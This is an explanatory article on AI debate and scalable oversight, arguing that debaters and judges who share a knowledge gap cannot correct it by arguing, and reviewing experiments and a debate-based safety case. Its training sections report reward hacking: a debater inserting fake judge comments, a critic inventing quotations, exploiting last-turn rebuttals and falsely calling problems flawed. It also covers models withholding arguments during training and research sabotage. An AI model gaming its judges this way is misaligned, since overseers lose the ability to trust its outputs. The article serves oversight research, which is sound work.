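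After longer discussions, the models' answers were almost never independent. On questions where the models initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% after separate reflection. Based on how often they were right or wrong together, three models that discussed a question were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three that reflected separately.

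Many models changed their answers before writing any reasons. Batra and colleagues took cases in which a model had changed its answer and had the model answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With Qwen, this immediate answer matched the final one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for changes made during reflection. The difference was smaller with Llama, at 52.4% against 35.4%. The reasons a model gives for agreeing may therefore come after the decision, so they are weak evidence that it checked the answer independently.

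The models responded to one another's reasoning as well as their conclusions. With Qwen, the reasoning in a message accounted for about 69% of its influence, and the bare answer for the rest. A model also gave a message more weight if the writer was labeled as having a strong track record, which mattered more than whether the writer was labeled a professor. An AI judge might respond to such labels similarly. All three models were small, at 8 to 10 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

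In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 discussions that had ended in a wrong answer and classified by hand why each had failed. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In another 17, the right answer came up but the final step failed to select it. In the remaining 18, either a correct model gave in to the others or the exchange deteriorated into repetition and formatting problems.

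The 65% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that most discussions end in collective delusion. It also doesn't show that discussion caused the errors, since models that shared a misconception might have given the same wrong answer on their own.

The benchmark results also suggest that discussion helps less when a question depends on facts. With Qwen2.5-14B, discussion improved accuracy by 4.4 points on a mathematics test but by only 1 point on a test of general knowledge.

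Telling models to oppose each other lowered their scores. With GPT-4o-mini, a method that assigned one model to challenge the other averaged 60.1% on the text questions, compared with 66.2% for one model answering directly and 68.7% for a cooperative discussion. Instructing a model to disagree doesn't give it better reasons for disagreeing. But the experiment didn't directly test judged debate, because it didn't measure whether the arguments helped a weaker judge.

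### When models read a false source

In most of these experiments, the source of the models' errors is unknown. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) created the errors deliberately by giving one, two or all three models in a group a passage that supported a wrong answer, without warning them that it might be false. For comparison, they took a majority vote among three models that answered separately, with the same number reading the passage. The questions covered common sense, moral judgment and facts.

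When only one model had read the false passage, discussion was never clearly better than voting. On the moral questions, discussion was worse, by 7 to 12 points when it ended in a vote. The two uninformed models would usually have outvoted the misinformed one, but discussion gave that model a chance to persuade them.

The false answer spread mainly because the misinformed model disagreed with the others so often, not because it was unusually persuasive. When an uninformed model faced disagreement, it was no more likely to adopt the misinformed model's answer than any other dissenter's. The others adopted the false answer more often when the misinformed model spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

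Discussion beat voting when most or all of the models had read the false passage. For two of the three models tested, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, the advantage reached 24 points when the discussion ended in a vote and 29 points when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, benefited from discussion on some tasks but scored about 7 points lower with discussion than with voting on the common-sense questions.

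This is the most encouraging result for discussion, but it doesn't show that a group can overcome a shared knowledge gap. The models were much more accurate without the passage, so they often already knew the right answer or could work it out, and discussion could help them recover it. Models that had learned the false claim in training and never encountered the truth would have no right answer to recover. Even in this experiment, groups in which every model had read the passage remained 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single model that hadn't read it.

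Becker and colleagues also found that true information can spread well from one model to the others. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one of the three models produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one model produced only 25% to 28% of the harm from giving it to all three.

A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three models had received the passage and the group voted. Adding a model to list unsupported claims before the vote never helped. The warning works by making models rely less on a passage they can identify. A false belief from training would be harder to warn about because nothing identifies it.

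### AI reviewers and the weaknesses they miss

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports an experiment from December in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified.

Reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Similarly, models in the question-answering experiments came to agree more, with little or no gain in accuracy.

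Wei and colleagues then asked nine AI systems to decide which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. After reading the AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews.

These comparisons use human reviews as a benchmark, but human reviewers can report weaknesses that don't exist and miss real ones. The main measure gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed. The comparison of decisions also favours the human reviews, because the conferences had those reviews when they made their decisions.

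In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but their separate reviews, combined with those of the other systems, found 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An inserted mistake may conflict with something else in the paper, but noticing a deletion often requires knowing what the paper should have included.

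## Bringing in facts the debaters lack

Debaters who all lack a fact can't produce it by arguing for longer, so it has to come from outside the debate. It could come from a document, a computer program, an experiment, a human specialist or a model trained on different data, but someone first has to decide to consult that source. If Z is what the source returns, the upper limit on the transcript's information about Y changes from I(Y; K) to I(Y; K, Z), which is higher only if Z bears on the question.

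### Searching for the study

Suppose the study of the drug and the food came out after Alice and Bob finished training. Either of them could find it with a search tool and quote it to the doctor, but one of them has to search. The study is easy to find when the question names both the drug and the food. If the question is which foods the patient should avoid, a debater has to think of the right food or find a page that lists it. Developers can make every debater search before its first turn, however confident it is. Debaters who share a false belief might then come across the study even if neither doubted that belief.

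The study also has to be in the index. A search may miss it because it is too new, behind a paywall or in another language, and no search will find a trial that was never published. Finally, the doctor needs a way to check that Bob didn't invent the quotation, though even a genuine quotation can come from a badly run study.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave debaters sources to cite. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19 before 68 human judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, in which the consultant also had sources, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

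Citations did little to protect judges from a misleading consultant who had no opponent. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. However, the researchers supplied the sources in advance, so no debater had to work out what to look for. Every debate with human judges also included sources, so the results don't show how much the sources contributed.

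### When both debaters use the same source

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters search for facts themselves. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini assessed factual claims, one searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searching the live web. Each search returned three documents, and the debaters could rewrite their queries after reading each other's answers. They tried to agree, and a judge decided only if they failed, so the set-up falls between debate and group discussion.

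The researchers also tried other combinations of tools. The averages below cover four sets of 200 claims.

| What the two debaters could search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
| One the web, the other nothing | 55.1% |
| One Wikipedia, the other nothing | 61.1% |
| Both the web | 62.9% |
| Both Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

When one debater could already search Wikipedia, letting the other search it too added about 2 points, while letting the other search the web added about 10. This may be because a different index can turn up facts that the first one misses. If searches of two independent indexes each have a 60% chance of finding the drug study, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If both debaters search the same index with similar queries, the chance stays at about 60%.

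Rewriting the queries mattered less, adding at most 2.5 points on any set of claims, a gain that could be due to chance. It worked best when the debaters could see what was missing. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first searches returned statistics for single seasons, and a new query for his career total found the right number. Debaters who have found a confidently worded but outdated review have no sign that anything is missing.

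Tool-MAD's safeguard would also miss that problem. A debate can end early if both debaters give the same answer and their answers score well for relevance and faithfulness. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that follow from the retrieved documents. Suppose Alice and Bob both find old reviews that report no food interactions, so the search doesn't supply the fact missing from their training. Both answer "safe", every statement follows from the reviews, and the debate ends before a judge sees it.

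Search was much less successful on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. One debater searched a scholarly database and received summaries of three abstracts. Accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 22.5% for an earlier discussion method that used no search, and both are too low for a doctor to rely on.

### Calculators and code

A calculator's output follows from the numbers the debaters enter, so it can do computations they can't do themselves, but it can't bring in outside facts.

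Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested debates in which some debaters had a calculator but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, never did. The debaters argued over 100 school mathematics problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers measured how much better a model scores when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one, on a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

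A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, so debate's advantage was modest. The scores correspond to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of about 85% when the debaters wrote simultaneously and 81% without arguments.

The experiment gives little evidence of how much the calculator helped, because the summary scores combine debaters with and without one. The researchers also asked for wrong answers based on conceptual mistakes, because debaters with a calculator would be very unlikely to add two numbers wrongly. The calculator could therefore rarely settle the dispute. The researchers left web search, code execution and formal verification for later work.

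Running code can reveal facts that are hard to see by reading it. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of group discussion with a single model that reasoned step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, only AgentVerse beat the single model on one set of programming problems, by 86% to 78%. AgentVerse runs the programs and gives the models the results. On a second set, it scored 59% to the single model's 62%, so running code wasn't always enough.

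In the drug debate, Alice and Bob could write a program to simulate the level of the drug in a patient's blood. But if neither includes in the program the fact that the food blocks an enzyme, the simulated level will look normal. A graph of that level may even make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer, because it looks like evidence.

### When a little checking hurts

Developers could let the judge check what the debaters say, instead of giving the debaters tools. One experiment tested this with three fictional worlds. A language model wrote a page-long description of each world and 106 questions about the worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B then debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the description, but the judge could not. The judge could ask a separate model whether the description supported a particular statement from the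 debate, and that model had to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater won, 70B judge | Dishonest debater won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates, while each of the other figures came from 318. A judge with an error rate of 1.9% would get through 39 debates without a mistake nearly half the time.

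About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The checking model replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed", which made an honest debater appear to be lying.

About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes instead came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's whole case. For example, Bob might correctly say that the drug has been on sale for 20 years. If the doctor confirms this, Bob seems more reliable, although he has shown nothing about the food.

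A few checks can therefore mislead a judge who gives them too much weight. A checker that returned the relevant passage instead of a single word would prevent some of these mistakes. It still would not fill a gap in knowledge that the debaters share, because the experiment let the judge check only statements the debaters had made. If neither debater mentions the enzyme, the doctor has no statement about it to check. The doctor would be more likely to learn about it by asking an open question, such as what happens to blood levels of the drug after this meal.

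### Running an experiment

When nobody has the fact, a new observation is the only way to get it. Researchers accidentally discovered the interaction between grapefruit juice and felodipine this way.

Debate can help people choose an experiment if the debaters know part of the answer. If Alice says that the food blocks an enzyme and Bob says that the drug depends on that enzyme, the doctor has a reason to measure the drug's level in the blood. If neither debater suspects anything, routinely testing every new drug with a standard list of common foods works better, because nobody has to guess which food is dangerous. This testing will still miss foods that aren't on the list.

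An experiment can also miss the danger by measuring the wrong thing. If the combination seriously harms one patient in 100, a trial that gives it to 50 patients and counts serious harm has a 61% chance of finding none. Blood levels are more informative because they can change in every patient. In the felodipine follow-up, testing a single volunteer was enough to show the effect.

### Asking a specialist

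A human specialist can bring in experience that nobody has written down. A pharmacist may remember several patients who felt faint after taking the drug with the same breakfast. But the supervisor has to choose the right specialist, and a heart specialist who knows the drug well may know little about food. Specialists who trained on the same textbooks may also share the debaters' false belief.

How much power the specialist has over the verdict matters. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) studied this by having two AI models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, review proposals in 96 tasks with seven possible policies each. The best policy had the lowest total cost among those that respected a limit protecting one party. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

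Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same reviews. A recommendation took effect only if the reviewer gave correct figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't. The rule kept all 96 correct proposals, but it also blocked useful changes in cases where the proposal respected the limit and a better option was available. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, it cut the share of these cases that ended with the best choice by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral.

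These reviewers had no knowledge beyond the task, so a human specialist should do better, but the trade-off still applies. If the doctor requires a published trial before changing the verdict, a confused specialist can't overturn a correct answer, but the pharmacist who remembers the patients also can't correct a wrong one. As a compromise, the doctor could treat unproven experience as a reason to run a test.

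Models may also fail to ask for help. In a later version of the experiment, Ali let the reviewers escalate a case if they couldn't verify it. Neither model did so in 288 reviews, although Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals it saw. The tasks contained all the necessary information, so the reviewers had no missing fact to report, but the result is still a reason to doubt schemes that rely on models to call in a specialist.

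### Mixing models

A debater trained on different data may already know the fact. Unlike search, this remedy doesn't require anyone to realise in advance that the fact is missing. For the drug question, a model trained on nutrition research might mention the enzyme without being asked. Young's theorem supports this remedy in principle, but choosing models from different families only slightly changes how often they accept the same false claims.

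Early results from group discussion were encouraging. In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss reasoning problems and vote, with confident answers counting for more. The mixed group scored up to 11.4 percentage points higher than a group of ChatGPT copies. A group that included a specialist mathematics model scored 8 points higher on a mathematics test than both that model and GPT-4. Most of these tests used only 100 questions.

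Zhang and colleagues found that group discussion rarely beat a single model reasoning step by step, and they recommended mixing models. Their mixed groups randomly chose either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B for each turn. Across nine benchmarks, mixing improved four discussion methods by 2.7% to 8.2% compared with the average of the two models' separate results.

That average includes the weaker model. Compared with the same discussion method using GPT-4o-mini alone, mixing models changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.4 points. The best mixed group averaged 76.7%, while a single GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step averaged 77.0%. Most of the benefit came from questions that one of the two models could answer. When both were wrong, the mixed groups rarely found the right answer, as we would expect if the models lacked the same facts.

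Debaters can start with more varied answers without gaining any new knowledge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, took ten answers from one model and started a discussion with the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. But on a broad test of knowledge, both models then scored about 2 points lower than an ordinary vote, even though the groups more often had a right answer to choose from.

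Zhu and colleagues also trained the models to state their confidence and to consider one another's. Combined with the varied first answers, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 54.8% to 61.9% on formal logic, but only from 76.4% to 76.9% on the knowledge test. In their extension of the urn theory, average belief in the right answer rises with each round if more confident answers are more likely to be right. That condition fails when the debaters share a false belief. If Alice and Bob are both sure the drug is safe, giving confident answers more weight makes the error harder to correct.

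### The price of a different debater

A different model may bring in errors as well as knowledge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three models on general knowledge questions. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B were right 57.8% of the time after discussion. When the much weaker Mistral-7B replaced one of them, accuracy fell to 43.6%. A group with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral improved during discussion, from 57.8% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so adding the other two models lowered accuracy.

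Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, formed mixed teams of ten, with five copies of each of two small models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of the two single-model teams. On difficult arithmetic, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% after discussion, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. Llama and Ministral did better together, scoring 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for the better of the two alone. These results come from a single run with 100 questions per test, but they suggest that a supervisor can't predict the effect of mixing without testing the particular models.

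Discussion also removed some of the correct answers that mixing models had supplied. On hard science and logic questions, at least one member of the Qwen and Llama team was right 74.7% of the time before discussion and 65.0% after it. When the models instead revised their answers separately, this rose to 81.3%. It may therefore be better to collect each model's facts before the debaters read each other's arguments, and to give the judge all of them.

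If the debaters are unequal, the weaker one may be unable to refute the stronger one's lies, which is another problem that these group discussions don't measure. Suppose Alice is a powerful general model and Bob is a small model trained on nutrition. Bob knows that the food blocks the enzyme, but Alice invents a convincing reason why the effect doesn't matter, and he can't find the flaw. The doctor then hears the fact and dismisses it. To keep Bob's knowledge but make the debaters equal, Bob could be a witness instead. A second copy of Alice could question him, check his sources and argue against the first copy.

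### Another round or another observation?

A supervisor with limited time and money has to choose between letting the debaters continue and looking for new evidence. An invented example shows how to compare the two. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the combination is harmful. Allowing a harmful combination causes a loss of 100 units, and forbidding a harmless one causes a loss of 5. The expected loss is 10 if the doctor allows the combination and 4.5 if the doctor forbids it, so the doctor should forbid it.

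Now suppose a laboratory test detects 90% of harmful combinations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the doctor follows the test, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 from missed harms and 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 from needless bans, or 1.45 in total, so the test is worth up to about 3 units. Another round of debate is worth nothing if the debaters have nothing relevant to add, but it could be worth more than the test if one of them may still be holding back a decisive fact.

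More argument makes sense when the answer follows from what the participants already have, as with a disputed step in a proof or a program, especially if the judge can check it. It also helps when the debaters know different things and each turn still brings up something new, or when a debater hasn't yet answered a specific objection. If the last round only repeated earlier points, the next one probably will too. In the M3MAD-Bench tests, Li and colleagues found little benefit from extra rounds of group discussion. Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy rose until the third round and slipped in the fourth, even though their debaters could search for new documents in every round.

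An observation is the better choice when the dispute rests on a fact that neither debater can prove, when both rely on one source, when the question concerns events after their training ended, or when the judge keeps changing sides without learning anything new. If the debaters say "We know of no interaction," the doctor should ask whether anyone has tested for one. The doctor should also ask whether anyone has tested a claim the debaters agree on if they are copies of each other or have read the same documents.

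When debaters firmly share a false belief, their debate may show none of these signs, because it looks like an easy case in which both sides are right. The supervisor therefore has to spend some of the budget checking undisputed verdicts. If 5% of these verdicts are wrong, a reliable check of 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

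## What shared gaps mean for training and for safety cases

If a doctor follows a wrong debate verdict, a patient may suffer. A wrong verdict used in training changes the model, which can then repeat the mistake in answers that nobody debates. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly for training, and researchers have since sketched a safety case that depends on it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

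In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Alice solve a problem and Bob criticise her solution. An AI judge then voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. If six votes were in her favour, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. One model played both parts, and training adjusted its weights to make the better-rewarded responses more likely.

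In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that compares eight attempts at the same question. Training favours the attempts that earn more reward than the average of the eight and discourages the others.

An invented example shows how this can reinforce a shared false belief. Suppose the drug is dangerous with the food, but the model believes it is safe. In seven of eight attempts, Alice answers "safe", Bob has no good objection, and she scores 0.9. In the eighth, she happens to answer "dangerous", can't support it, and scores 0.2. The average is about 0.81, so training makes the "safe" answers, which score 0.09 above it, more likely and the correct answer, which scores 0.61 below it, less likely.

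Eventually all eight attempts answer "safe" and receive about the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward a different answer. Any remaining differences in reward come from how Alice argues, so the model may learn to defend the false answer more persuasively.

The error can also pass to the next generation of models. The DeepMind researchers expect that developers may use each generation to judge the training of the next, in which case the new judge would already favour "safe". If the model being trained has read the decisive study, Alice can cite it, but the judge will never have heard of the study and will have learned to give the opposite answer.

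Bob has a reason to break the agreement, because he gets more reward when Alice loses. In the DeepMind experiment, he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. When he had no real flaw to report, he quibbled over the wording of the problem. A trained Bob would therefore probably object to "safe", but he would object to a correct answer too. The judge would see what looked like a real dispute but learn nothing from it about the food.

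### Random errors and systematic errors

Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they are random. Suppose the judge gets each verdict backwards with probability e, whatever the question. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the right answer's advantage is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

When the judge's error rate e is 40%, the right answer still earns 0.2 more on average than the wrong one. Individual verdicts often mislead the model, but the errors cancel out over enough attempts.

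Now suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on 95 topics out of 100, but backs the false answer 80% of the time on the other five. It is right 77% of the time overall, compared with 60% for the judge with random errors. But on those five topics the false answer gets 0.6 more reward on average than the true one, so further training makes the model more reliably wrong. The less accurate judge could in principle train a model to be right on all 100 topics, provided the model sometimes produces the right answers.

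Systematic errors may be easier to learn than the task. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of their mathematics problems, a model rewarded from an answer key improved quickly on those problems but did worse on new ones. Training with rewards from an AI judge carried over better to new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, if a judge always trusts confident review articles, a model could learn to rely on them for every drug, including drugs whose reviews are out of date.

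### What the training experiments tested

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) noted in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate, but their own training did. They used two-option questions about stories that both debaters could read, and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time.

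In the 2026 experiments, Alice instead wrote her own answer. The DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They compared debate with two kinds of training without a critic, one using rewards from the same judge and the other using rewards based on an answer key.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
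|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training went on, which the researchers consider more important. Without a critic, training led to reward hacking: accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She did not do this when there was a critic. This stability would be valuable to a developer with no answer key, who can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

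The statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so it somewhat overstates how certain the gain in peak accuracy is. The method also needed a limit on the length of Bob's critiques, because without one he won almost every debate by writing at length.

Some tactics the model learned would be more dangerous if facts were missing. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem. A judge can check these claims against the text, but it couldn't check an invented medical study that way. Without a critic, Alice also sometimes earned high rewards by declaring a problem flawed, although every problem had a solution. A judge that accepts this excuse could also reward a debater for falsely claiming not to know something.

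Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on harder problems from a standard mathematics dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised Alice's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training with an answer key, though each method was run only once. In the longer version of the debate, Bob learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in his last turn, when Alice could no longer reply, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

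Alice's accuracy rose anyway. This is possible because training depends on which answers are rewarded more. If the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions are still rewarded more often. But when the debaters share a false belief, training favors the wrong answer.

Wells and colleagues also tried letting both debaters propose solutions, but the two often proposed essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. So the researchers made one debater a critic to encourage disagreement.

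Evidence is mixed on whether training the critic helps. In preliminary DeepMind tests, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that improving both sides was no better than improving Alice against a fixed critic. Its experiments imitated training by sampling many responses and keeping the best, which can only select arguments the model already makes occasionally. Full training can gradually reach arguments the model would almost never have made at the start, so the two findings may be compatible.

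In a further DeepMind test, Bob was trained with an answer key and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The researchers take this as evidence that training brought out an ability he already had. A model that has never encountered a fact has no such hidden ability for training to bring out.

None of these experiments tests debate when every debater lacks a relevant fact. The mathematics problems contain everything needed to solve them, and both sides had the text in the story debates. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, but they too used reasoning tasks with verifiable answers.

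The debaters and judges may also share blind spots that these tests can't isolate. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about debate experiments, warned that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge.

Developers could look for these shared gaps during training by separately scoring questions about discoveries made after the debaters' and judge's training data ended. If the model gives the same wrong answers to these questions more consistently while its mathematics scores improve, debate is reinforcing a shared error that doesn't show up in the overall score.

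### A safety case built on debate

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the UK AISI sketch, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. They try to show that the agent won't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four key claims.

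1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible. Formally, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

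Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case based on debate. One of the main things missing is an exploration guarantee, which they define as evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. A model might deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training never reinforces it. To check for this, developers could freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, she probably wasn't benefiting from arguments that Bob had held back.

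In the drug debate, this test would give a reassuring result. However long Bob trains, he can't cite a study he has never seen, so Alice keeps winning with "safe". An exploration guarantee can show only that the debaters are using the information they have, so the first claim can be true even when both lack the relevant fact.

**The claim most at risk is the second, that good play leads to correct answers.** Developers often can't check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, in which human judges, or an AI that simulates them, settle every possible line of argument and counterargument. The safety case requires that debate give nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers be mostly true.

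If the judges also lack the fact, the full process leads to the conclusion that the drug is safe, and debate reproduces that wrong answer perfectly. If the judges happen to know that the food blocks an enzyme, the full process would bring this out because it covers every question. A debate follows only one line of argument, and debaters who don't suspect the enzyme won't choose the line that leads to it. In an online comment on the guarantees for this kind of debate, Irving listed as a requirement that Alice "knows how to correctly answer claims".

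The safety case therefore also needs good human input. People's judgments must be free of large systematic errors, and so must the AI's simulation of those judgments. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking human judgments against known answers in fields like mathematics, and looking for known biases elsewhere. They accept that unknown biases could remain, and expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

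### Why the stakes have to be low

Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper. Developers keep retraining it on debates about its actions so they can correct bad behaviour before it does much harm.

This protection depends on retraining to remove errors. Suppose each wrong decision causes a loss of at most 1 unit and developers retrain after every 100 decisions. The total loss is at most 100 units if retraining removes the mistake, but if the judge shares the false belief, the mistake survives and can cause a loss of up to 10,000 units over 10,000 decisions. The third claim is therefore vulnerable too, especially when a new discovery makes an old answer wrong and neither the debaters nor the judge learns of it.

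As a stricter check, the sketch requires the finished paper to pass several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing an error, only about one error in 3,000 would survive five debates. But if every debate relies on the same false belief, passing five is hardly more reassuring than passing one.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect. This assumption allows for errors clustering where they do the most harm, but it still requires a reliable limit on the number of errors. Suppose a developer finds a 1% error rate on questions with known answers. If another 3% of the questions in real use fall in a shared knowledge gap, and the system gets them all wrong, the true rate is about 4%, but the developer has no answer key for detecting the difference.

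The setting also has an advantage over the drug debate, because the agent can run experiments in its data centre. If it wrongly believes that a training method works, it may discover the mistake by trying the method. Buhl and colleagues also describe a second copy of the system that advises researchers but can't run code, so it would need someone else to do the experiment.

### An honest model can still be wrong

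Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This suits a safety case, since wrong answers can do harm whatever their cause. In ordinary speech, though, a person who sincerely reports a false belief is honest but mistaken. If Alice says a drug is safe because she believes it is, she is honest in the everyday sense, even if the drug puts a patient in hospital.

Better incentives might make a model reveal a danger it is hiding, but not one it has never encountered. Sincere errors are less threatening in one respect, because the model isn't choosing them to cause harm or escape notice. But suppose the research agent sincerely reports that a monitoring tool catches every attempt to hide malicious code, because the tool catches every known method. A company that relies on the report will miss a new method that evades the tool, just as it would if the agent had lied.

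Winning debates is weak evidence that a model is sincere. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters were told to use persuasive rhetoric and were not allowed to concede. Developers who want to know whether a model is honest therefore need to ask for its own view outside the debate and check separately whether that view is true.

### How far can oversight be trusted?

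Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current alignment methods, at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, meaning aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

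One safety case based on debate suggests why oversight might succeed even though debaters don't know everything. It is limited to a slightly superhuman system in a setting where a few mistakes are tolerable. According to the paper, developers can make progress on each missing piece of the case and combine debate with independent evidence of safety. Each cautious deployment could also supply facts that earlier debaters lacked, which is similar to how human science advances. A supervised AI that lacks facts nobody yet knows is no worse off than a careful human researcher.

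Yudkowsky's pessimism is easiest to defend when the missing fact is one that nobody can learn safely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. Suppose two models debate whether a training method will keep such a system safe. Neither they nor the judge have observed one, so all the evidence comes from weaker systems. The debaters might sincerely agree that the method will work because it has always worked before. Building the system would settle the question, but if they are wrong, there may be no chance to retrain it.

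Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he doesn't seem satisfied with present methods. When 80,000 Hours asked him in June 2026 when would be the right time to slow AI development, he answered "Now." According to Reed, who interviewed him, Irving also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. That would make it riskier for developers to rely on what they had learned from weaker models.

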